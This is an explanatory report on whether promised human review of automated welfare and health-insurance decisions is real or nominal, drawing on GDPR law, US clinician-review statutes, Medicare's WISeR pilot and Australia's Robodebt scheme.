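# Promised and actual human review in welfare and health insurance decisions

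## What human review means in a benefit or insurance decision

Human review of a welfare benefit or insurance claim means that a person examines the individual case, before or after the decision, and has the power to change the result. Governments and insurers that use software for these decisions often promise such review. A wrong result can leave someone unable to pay the rent or without a place in a nursing home, and software will repeat a mistake in every case that fits the same pattern. In several large programmes, the promised reviewer was missing or could do very little. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the information, time or power to change the result. To distinguish nominal review from real review, one has to know at what stage a person was involved and what that person could do.

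### Four steps

Most of these decisions have four steps. Someone, or a computer program, selects the case from thousands. The agency or insurer decides what the person will get or owe. It notifies the person, usually by letter or through an online account. The person may then appeal. For example, software selects a hospital bill, the insurer refuses to pay because it judges the care medically unnecessary (a medical necessity denial), the insurer sends a letter, and the patient can appeal.

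In an invented example, a tenant's rent allowance from her city falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns above 1,000 in a month. She reported earnings of 1,000 euros for March, but her employer's payroll record shows 1,300 because it includes a 300-euro refund for train tickets she bought for work. Under the city's rules, refunded expenses are not earnings, so she owes nothing. The city's software compares the two numbers, flags her case and enters a debt of 150 euros, half the difference. A check of her March payslip would have shown that the extra 300 euros was a refund.

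Several people were involved in this case. An analyst at the city wrote the comparison and chose which mismatches were worth pursuing. A clerk at the employer typed in the 1,300. An official checked the tenant's address, signed the letter and now answers the phone. If she objects, an appeals officer will read her payslip. The city can truthfully say that humans were involved, but nobody has examined whether she owes 150 euros. That check belonged in the deciding step, when a person or a system sets the outcome, but the software carried out that step alone.

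The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes who counts as a reviewer in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). An analyst who merely designs a system does not count, because that work ends long before anyone's case arises. Nor does a clerk who enters data if the system then makes the decision. The guidance requires a reviewer to check every case before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked.

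Australia's aged care assessments closely resemble the invented case in this respect. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the system, a professional interviews the older person and records the facts, then two algorithms determine the person's funding and priority.

An appeal can be a real review of the case, but it comes too late to meet the ICO's timing rule and covers only people who object. If the city sends 1,000 such letters and 50 people object, the appeals officer examines 50 cases and the other 950 debts stand, right or wrong. Some people stay silent because they agree, but others didn't understand the letter or never got it. Moynihan's *Robodebt* recounts that in the Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, the agency took silence as acceptance of the debt.

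### Selecting and deciding

A flag is a mark or risk score that picks a case for checking. It is not yet a decision about what the person gets, and much confusion about human review comes from treating flags as decisions.

The Dutch data protection authority worked through the difference for tax returns in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, in principle forbids decisions that rest on automated processing alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. Dutch tax software sorts returns into those that an official should check and those that can go through. Selection for a manual check does not by itself alter anyone's legal position. If an official then examines the return properly, the assessment that follows is not a purely automated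 decision. The returns that the software leaves alone go straight to an automatic assessment, which does have legal effect. In that arrangement the flagged taxpayer gets a human being and the unflagged one does not. (The authority considered this lawful, because the amount of tax does not rest on the risk profile.)

The distinction can become unclear in two ways. First, the flag itself may do harm. The authority considers the inconvenience of an ordinary check too slight to count, but a raised chance of serious consequences can count, as can effects that last, recur or carry over into other settings, for instance when an office stores and shares a risk score. Second, the reviewer may follow the flag so regularly that it effectively decides the case. The authority cites a December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scoring, which held that a score itself had a significant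 effect if the bank almost always followed it. For the same reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone.

Even an office that knows the distinction finds it hard to keep the steps apart. In a letter of August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required, among other things, that a risk selection have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. In its reply, the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, summarized the authority's concern as being that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Someone outside the office cannot tell these two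 failings apart.

### Four questions

A person placed at the right step may still be unable to do anything useful. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening in the system, access to the relevant information, the agency to replace the system's output with a different result, and intentions that fit the role. It adds a fifth condition, sufficient time. Someone judging a claimed review from documents and testimony can reduce these conditions to four questions.

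1. Was a person still at the deciding step?
2. Could that person see why the system had selected the case?
3. Was there time to examine it?
4. Was the person free to disagree?

There is no separate question about intentions because a case file rarely reveals them. They show in targets and penalties, which affect how much time reviewers have and how free they are to disagree.

The other questions about human review apply only if a person was involved at the deciding step, but that person's presence alone proves little. Under draft guidelines issued by the EU's data protection regulators in 2017, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee just rubber-stamps automatically generated profiles, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. The overseer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

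A reviewer who knows why the system picked a case knows where to look. An official who reads "payroll 300 euros above declared earnings, March" will open the March payslip, while one who reads only "risk: high" may search the whole file and miss the discrepancy, or may treat the score as evidence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore expects the official to know how the selection works and how it shapes the eventual decision. But an explanation can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and attached a limited but easily read explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly.

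Time is the easiest of the four to quantify. Suppose that opening the tenant's payslip and comparing it with her declaration takes five minutes. An official can do that for 84 people in a seven-hour day. If there are 420 cases on the list, the official has one minute for each, which is too little to check the payslip. The time needed depends on the judgement. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether it shows an offence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift. Even with enough time, reviewers may rely too much on the machine, including experienced ones. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool, and accuracy dropped significantly among both junior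 and senior readers when the suggestion was wrong.

Human review also requires the power to disagree with the software, which an organisation can grant in its rules but deny in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for an explicit statement of the power in the reviewer's task description, and for records of every override and of how often reviewers disagree with one another. An outsider testing a claim of human review should ask for the same records.

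Reviewers who are free to disagree with a recommendation may not use that freedom well. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

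If the answer to any of the four questions is "no", the review is nominal. Four "yes" answers show that a real review was possible, not that the result was right. If the city's own rules had wrongly counted refunded train tickets as earnings, a careful official with plenty of time would still have confirmed the tenant's debt. The EDPS makes a similar point about design, saying that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the risk before putting the system into service.

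### Fixed rules and learned scores

The software in the tenant's case didn't need artificial intelligence to subtract one number from another and halve the result. Real systems range from such arithmetic to statistical models that adjust themselves. Robodebt was at the simple end. The Royal Commission that investigated it, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found "a system of business rules" that stayed the same until a human changed it. Australia's national auditor likewise describes the aged care tool as a rules-based algorithm in ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. At the other end, the Dutch childcare benefits system gave applicants risk scores and had a self-learning mechanism, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*.

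Unlike an agency with a learned score, an agency with a simple system can argue that its officials made the decision when they wrote the rule. The ICO accepts similar reasoning for a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it takes and has a machine reject the others. The argument works for cards because nothing about the customer needs assessing. It works badly for the tenant. The city's officials decided that half of any extra earnings comes off the allowance, but none of them made the mistaken decision that her 300 euros were earnings.

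### The five main cases

Two of the five cases come from American health insurance. In one, Cigna's doctors reportedly signed off on denials in batches. The other concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care (nursing, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay). Patients have sued insurers over its use in Medicare Advantage plans, and the insurers dispute the allegations. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans.

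The numbers of people affected need careful reading because the sources count different things. Moynihan's figure for Robodebt, nearly 381,000, covers people who received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero, not everyone who got a letter. He dates the scheme from 2016 to 2020, while the EDPS dates it from 2016 to 2019.

For aged care, Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* puts the number of older Australians who use the home support system at an estimated 1.1 million. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. None of these figures is a count of the people whom the tool has classified. Sources also differ on the starting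 date. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* says assessors lost the power to override on 1 November 2025, while ANAO says the single assessment system started in December.

| Case | Country | Years | Decision at stake | People affected | Question the review failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australia | 2016 to 2019 or 2020 | Whether a welfare recipient had to repay money | Nearly 381,000 compensated or with debts cut to zero, by Moynihan's count | Was a person still at the deciding step? |
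| Childcare benefits scandal | Netherlands | Risk scoring from 2013 | Whether a family's claim was incorrect or fraudulent | Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, according to Amnesty International | Could that person see why the system had selected the case? |
| Cigna's batch denials | United States | Public since 2023 | Whether the insurer paid a medical claim | No agreed count of patients | Was there time to examine it? |
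| nH Predict | United States | Public since 2023 | How long a plan paid for care after a hospital stay | No agreed count of patients | Was the person free to disagree? (alleged) |
| Aged care assessments | Australia | From late 2025 | Funding level and priority for care at home | No agreed count of people classified | Was the person free to disagree? |

The last column gives one failing for each case, though some had more. The aged care assessments could also go under the question about the deciding step, since the assessor collects the facts and the software determines the result. Robodebt is harder to place than the table suggests, because accounts differ on whether a person was at the deciding step. The EDPS describes employees who were formally responsible for checking the debt notices but, under pressure to issue them in volume, approved many without proper review. In Moynihan's account,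 a debt could result simply from a recipient's failure to answer, without anyone reviewing it.

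## Establishing exactly what was promised

Suppose an insurer announces that a medical professional reviews every denial. That claim is too vague for anyone outside the company to check. The professional could be a surgeon reviewing a request for surgery or a nurse reviewing a request for a cancer drug. The review could happen before the denial letter goes out or only after the patient complains. The professional might see the full medical record or only a one-line summary from the insurer's software, and might have the power to approve the care or only to send the file to a manager.

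A testable version of the promise would fill these gaps by specifying that, before the insurer sends a denial, a physician trained in the relevant field reads the patient's records and the treating doctor's request, and can approve the care without anyone's permission. This version would be false if a log showed that denial letters went out before the physician opened the files, or if an internal manual required a supervisor's consent for every approval. Neither finding would contradict the original announcement.

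A promise of human review may cover only some decisions. A promise to review denials doesn't cover approvals or delays, and a promise to review "clinical" denials doesn't cover requests that the insurer rejects because a form is missing.

It also matters whether a law requires the review. If so, a regulator may be able to fine the organisation and a court may be able to set the decision aside. If the organisation only volunteered an assurance, breaking it may lead to nothing more than embarrassment, unless a contract repeats the assurance or consumer law treats it as misleading.

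### European law and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely on automated processing". *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes that qualification as a long-standing concern. The article defines neither "solely" nor human review, so an agency could try to avoid the restriction by having one employee approve the software's output before the decision letter goes out. The 2017 draft guidelines on rubber-stamping were meant to stop this.

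Article 22 allows a fully automated decision when a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. A benefits office is more likely to rely on an authorising law, which must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list those safeguards, so whether a claimant can demand human intervention may depend on the national statute.

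In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a decision is not automated because an employee formally makes it. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was referred by the administrative court in Wiesbaden and concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely a person is to pay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the scores and banks decided on the loans, so it was not obvious that SCHUFA had decided anything. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains the court's reasoning. The German court had reported that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and that an insufficient one led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice therefore treated the score itself as the decision. It was also concerned that people would otherwise lose protections attached to automated decisions, such as the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

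The judgment also settled that an organisation can breach Article 22 even if nobody has objected, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The ruling makes the record of what staff did with the scores more relevant to testing a claim of review than their job description. It sets no percentage at which following scores becomes automation, and the court accepted the German court's description of lending practice without measuring that practice. A high rate of agreement can be innocent, since a careful official will usually agree with an accurate system. An agency with a high rate therefore has to show what its officials examined before they agreed.

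### Clinician-review laws in the United States

American health insurance law more often specifies the profession of the person who decides. California, for example, has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. Such a rule excludes clerks and, on a natural reading, software, but it does not specify how much of the file the reviewer must read.

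The federal rule for Medicare Advantage, which has applied to coverage since January 2024, goes further. A physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise suited to the service must review a medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. The plan must base the decision on the patient's medical history, the recommendations of the patient's physicians and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance on how these requirements apply to algorithms. A plan may use an algorithm to help make the decision, but it breaks the rule if the algorithm's output rests on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's record. A predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending post-acute care. The rule sets no minimum time for the review and does not define an adequate examination.

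California's Senate Bill 1120 addresses software directly. Other states later passed laws that sound similar in headlines but have different requirements.

| State law | What the human must do | Does it define review? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed clinician competent in the issue decides medical necessity, considering the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on these grounds. | In part: it lists what the clinician must consider, with no minimum time |
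| Texas, SB 815, passed in 2025 | People make the adverse determination. An automated system may not make it, "wholly or partly". | No |
| Nebraska, LB 77, in force since January 2026 | A human contribution is implied, because artificial intelligence may not be the sole basis for a denial. | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. | In part: it demands independence, with no test for it |

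Maryland's law of 2025 also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care.

The differences between these state laws matter when software recommends a denial and a doctor opens the file, reads only the recommendation and signs after ten seconds. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's signature supplied a second basis for the denial. That argument would be weaker in Arizona because the doctor relied solely on a recommendation, and in California because the doctor skipped the patient's history. In Texas, the case would depend on whether software "partly" makes the determination when a doctor adopts its recommendation without reading the rest of the file.

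One also has to check which law governs the plan, because state insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employer plans that pay claims with the employer's own money.

### The insurers' pledge of June 2025

In June 2025, major American health insurers pledged to cut back and speed up prior authorization, in which a provider asks for approval before giving a treatment. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pledge's goals include real-time approvals for most requests by 2027 and a guarantee that medical professionals "review all clinical denials".

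The part about denials is the hardest to test. The insurers said they already met this standard, so it can't be tested by looking for a change in their behaviour. "Medical professionals" is broader than "physicians", and the pledge doesn't define "review". Progress on the rest of the pledge wouldn't show that denials were being reviewed. An insurer could drop prior authorization for hundreds of services and answer most of the remaining requests within seconds while its doctors signed denials without reading them. Anyone checking compliance would need the insurers' records of who opened which file and for how long, which the pledge doesn't require them to publish.

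### A live example: Medicare's WISeR pilot

Within days of celebrating the pledge, CMS announced a programme that extended prior authorization (Yaver, 2026, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*). The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It applies to Original Medicare, the government's own programme, which had seldom required advance approval. Six technology companies each use artificial intelligence and machine learning to check requests in one state. *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (Financial Express) lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

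CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The concern has some basis, as average Medicare spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in Financial Express.

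**Who decides.** *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how payment is decided. A provider can ask for approval in advance, and the vendor then issues a provisional affirmation or a "non-affirmation". If the provider goes ahead after a non-affirmation, the regional contractor that pays Medicare bills denies the claim. A provider can also treat the patient without asking first. The contractor then sends the bill to the vendor for review, and pays or refuses according to the vendor's answer. In both cases the contractor issues the formal denial but the vendor determines the outcome, so any human reviewer who takes part in the decision must be at the vendor.

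CMS states on its main page for the programme that all recommendations for non-payment are "determined by appropriately licensed clinicians". In a fact sheet for providers, it adds that the vendors employ these clinicians. Elsewhere, CMS describes the clinicians' role differently, and each description would have to be tested differently.

The most demanding promise is in the CMS list of questions and answers, where a recommendation against coverage is "made by an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine". Verifying this would require evidence that the clinician reached a judgement. Another answer on the same page requires a clinician to review non-affirmations, which "cannot be performed solely by technology". A vendor could satisfy this second wording with software that does nearly all the work and a clinician who signs at the end. The word "solely" creates the same weakness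 in Article 22.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* contains a third version. When a vendor is about to refuse a request for prior authorization, a clinician reviews it "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". For bills that arrive after treatment, the clinician's task is "to determine whether Medicare coverage criteria are met". The difference may be careless drafting, but a reviewer told to confirm a refusal has less reason to look for grounds to approve than one asked whether the criteria are met.

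The promise of clinician review covers only some approvals. Under the payment document, a clinician reviews every bill that arrives after treatment, including those the vendor ends up approving. For requests made in advance, no version of the promise requires a clinician to look at an approval. So Innovaccer did not break the promise by planning to approve every prior authorization request automatically until its software was fully functional, as it told CMS shortly before the launch.

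The WISeR assurance covers who reviews a case, not how quickly. California's law, by contrast, forbids software to delay care on medical necessity grounds. CMS separately expects vendors to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained from CMS. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS confronted Genzeon over 459 cases awaiting a decision letter and Zyter over its failure to send any such letters. A patient in one of those queues could wait weeks for treatment even if the vendor kept its promise about clinicians.

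**How CMS pays the vendors.** A vendor earns money when it refuses a request and the refusal stands. For prior authorization, CMS calculates the payment by taking the average regional spending on the service, applying a discount and a payment rate, and adjusting for the vendor's quality score. In *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts the vendors' share at up to 25 percent of savings. It also quotes a warning by CMS's actuary that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

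If a hypothetical service has average spending of $2,000 and the vendor's share is 25 percent, ignoring the discount, a refusal that stands earns the vendor $500 and an approval earns nothing. EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a poorly performing vendor would still collect at least $450 for that refusal.

CMS points to several restraints on this incentive. The vendor loses the payment if the provider wins on resubmission or appeal. It can be paid only once per patient for a given service, but must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria and can expel an inaccurate vendor. These measures make a wrongful refusal less profitable if somebody challenges it or an auditor finds it, but they have less effect on refusals that patients accept. The arrangement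 also gives the vendor a financial interest in the decisions of the clinicians it employs, though that alone does not show that any vendor has pressed them to refuse.

EFF reports that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that a Washington vendor approved 47 percent of requests up to 30 March. According to Hanson, CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

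The figures justify CMS's questions but cannot show whether a clinician examined the cases. If a vendor refused 10,000 requests over 60 working days, ten clinicians each spending seven hours a day on them would have about 25 minutes per refusal. A single clinician would have about two and a half minutes. The published count would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require staffing and time records.

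The drop in treatment leaves the same uncertainty. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

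**The records lawsuit.** On 29 January 2026 EFF asked CMS for records about WISeR, including vendor agreements, audits, and tests of the software for accuracy and bias. It sued in March under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks the court to order the release of these records. It does not ask the court to rule on any patient's denial, so a win for EFF would not determine whether clinicians did their job.

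CMS has since released records in batches. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on 27 October. As of 2 December 2026, EFF's case page listed no ruling. The pilot continues. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled.

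The released material does not show whether the promise was kept. It includes the vendors' agreements, status reports, complaints from providers and CMS's warning letters, but EFF's list of it includes no logs of individual clinical reviews. The evidence of failure mostly concerns late answers and faulty software, which the promise does not cover. Blank decision letters are more suggestive of missing reviews, since a clinician who had examined a case should have had reasons to write down, but a fault in the letter system could also have produced them. Zyter told CMS that its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process", but Zyter is a vendor describing its own work.

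CMS's audits may not settle whether the promise was kept, either. The agency says they check whether decisions match Medicare's coverage rules, so a vendor could pass with software that applies the rules correctly and clinicians who sign whatever it proposes. Showing that the promise was kept would require a sample of refusals, with records of what the software proposed, when the clinician opened and closed the patient's records, and what the clinician decided. The sample should also include requests that the software proposed to refuse but the clinician approved, because they are the clearest sign that a clinician could change the result. Finding refusals that no clinician had opened would be enough to show that the promise was broken, at least in its strict form.

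### What common wordings leave open

**"Human in the loop"** means that a person is involved somewhere in a process, but doesn't specify what that person does. In Medical Device Network's *Medicare AI pilot must keep human in the loop to ensure transparency*, an industry expert uses the phrase for the review he wants, with decisions that are "clinician-led and patient-specific". EFF uses it for the minimum an organisation could provide under that name, which it considers "probably not enough". Its objection, reported in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, is that the safeguard depends on whether the person has time to evaluate the request and authority to override the software.

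**"Not used to make coverage determinations"** rules out only one use of a program. The program could still select which patients' care the insurer re-examines, set the date of that review, or supply the target managers use to judge their staff. If "making" a determination means signing it, the statement is true whenever a person signs. The banks in the SCHUFA case made the loan decisions in that sense, but the court still treated the score as a decision because the banks' decisions regularly followed from it.

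An organization that calls its program **"a guide"** admits that staff see the output and implies that they may depart from it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has described nH Predict this way, and has also denied that the tool is used to make coverage determinations. The description doesn't specify how often staff depart from the guide or what happens to those who do. An insurer could support the description by publishing the share of cases in which staff chose a different result, along with any target or disciplinary rule tied to the program's estimate. If staff had to explain every departure to a manager but could follow the estimate without comment, calling the program a guide would be misleading even though the rules allowed them to disagree.

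## Was a person still deciding? Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the Australian government's attempt to recover overpaid welfare benefits by comparing two sets of records. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, held the earnings that recipients had declared, and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) held the annual totals that employers had reported. When the two disagreed, the recipient might have hidden some wages, or the records might have covered different periods. Before 2015, a compliance officer tried to find out which. From 2016, software settled many cases before any official had looked at them, and from 2017 staff took back part of the work. Whether a person decided therefore depends on when the debt arose, which may be why some accounts of Robodebt describe employees approving debts too hastily and others say no employee was involved.

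### The compliance officer's work before 2015

The comparison with tax records found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the department ranked them by risk and investigated only about 20,000, because checking the rest by hand would have cost too much. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

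An officer began with the person's file and contacted the recipient if the file didn't explain the mismatch. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof. Ignoring the notice did not yet create a debt, because the department still had to establish the person's earnings. The officer could write to the employer, who had to hand over payroll records showing what the person had earned in each fortnight. The officer then entered those amounts into a debt calculator and raised a debt if they showed an overpayment.

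Officers sometimes used income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treats the result as what the person earned in each. For someone on a steady wage, the result matches actual income. Departmental guidelines allowed averaging only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found that officers had seldom used averaging. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

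### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting each fortnight that she earned nothing. Her employer reports the A$26,000 to the ATO and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment.

The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and records an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits and reported zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that a recipient can earn A$100 before losing 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of A$1,000 would then cut the benefit by A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, and a ten per cent "recovery fee" raises the demand to A$6,435,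 although she owes nothing.

Averaging also halves her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so this doesn't offset the debt. With the right employment dates, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no overpayment. But employers did not have to give the ATO exact dates, and they often reported the entire year as the period of employment, even for a shorter job. The Royal Commission describes this in its overview, which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

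Averaging can also favour the recipient. Under the same invented rules, someone who was on benefits all year and hid earnings of A$200 in every second fortnight would owe A$50 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650. Averaging spreads the income to A$100 a fortnight, which a recipient may earn without losing any benefit, so no debt is calculated. Glenn found errors in both directions. He asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it told him it had not modelled this.

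The department had a warning about accuracy in 2014, when it compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That percentage shows that averaging was a poor substitute for an officer's calculation, though not how large the differences were or whom they favoured.

### From manual averaging to an online system

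In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of recipients made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the ATO's figure. If recipients nationwide behaved the same way, about 80 per cent of cases would rest on tax data that nobody had broken down by fortnight, 60 per cent because the recipient did not respond and 20 per cent because the recipient accepted the figure. Focusing on those who did not respond, the Royal Commission concluded that 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the campaign group Self Employed Australia.

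From July 2015, compliance officers manually applied the method that the department was building into its software, handling about 100,000 mismatches. Recipients who responded spoke to an officer, who could judge their explanation and enter the right figures. If a recipient did not respond, the department raised a debt from the tax data. The burden of disproving the debt now fell on the recipient, although an officer still handled the case.

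The software, called the Online Compliance Intervention, took over in July 2016 with a trial of about 1,000 cases and went into full use in September. It compared the records and sent the recipient a letter asking them to check the employer's figure online. If the recipient entered earnings for every fortnight, the software used those amounts. If the recipient left gaps, it filled them with averaged income. If the recipient didn't respond, or only confirmed the annual total, it averaged the whole amount. It then calculated the debt and could add the ten per cent fee. No official had to examine the case before the debt notice went out, and the software could pass an unpaid debt to a collection agency.

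The recipient was often the only person who could correct the figures before they became a debt, but few recipients had the information to do it. The early letters did not clearly explain averaging and left out the compliance team's telephone number. The Royal Commission found that staff had left the number out deliberately, to force people online, while compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months.

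Answering the letter could make matters worse. Glenn describes Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. Mr S confirmed the ATO's annual income figure because it was correct, and the system averaged it across fortnights and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and supplied more details, the debt fell to zero. In the older process, an officer who saw his irregular work history would have had a reason to ask which fortnights he had worked.

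After the debt notice, people could still get a human decision only if they pursued one. Another complainant, Ms D, asked online for a reassessment and said a text message confirmed the original decision at two the next morning. She took her payslips to a Centrelink office, and a specialist later cut her debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21. Ms H told the department that she had left her employer in November 2010, and uploaded her contract and bank statements. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there for the entire year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 eventually fell to zero, after a collection agency had demanded payment.

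In January 2017 the department paused the system to improve it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved. Staff then regained some tasks. They were to telephone recipients who had not completed the online process, assess complex or disputed cases by hand and help people the department had identified as vulnerable. The letters now included the helpline number. The system resumed after the Ombudsman's report in April. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists two later versions, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income.

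The online process worked so badly that the department took on many short-term and agency staff to deal with enquiries. Some lacked the expertise for the work, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These workers made it easier to reach a person, but the department could still raise a debt from averaged income if a recipient failed to provide acceptable fortnightly figures. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on that basis.

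### How many notices, debts and people

The older process produced about 20,000 reviews a year. From September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 notifications a week. Most of these cannot have been debt notices. At that rate the department would have sent about 300,000 between mid-September and the end of December, but Glenn counts 126,571 people who received debt notices from the online system in all of 2016. The weekly figure is better read as a count of letters, many of which asked about a mismatch.

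The Royal Commission reports that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those "subject to" the online system. That puts the total at about 131,000 people, which is close to Glenn's count of people with debt notices and far below the number of letters. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of the people who ended up with a debt.

The department initially identified 866,857 possible overpayments to examine from three financial years, and it later expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 alone. Neither figure is the number of people who owed money, because a mismatch could have an innocent explanation and one person could have mismatches in several years.

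Totals for the whole scheme vary because the sources count different things. The Royal Commission says the government reimbursed A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Adding the two sums could count some money twice, since the second may include debts that people had already repaid. Moynihan gives nearly the same figure but defines it more broadly. Field's "400,000-plus" in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* is a count of debts, and one person could have more than one.

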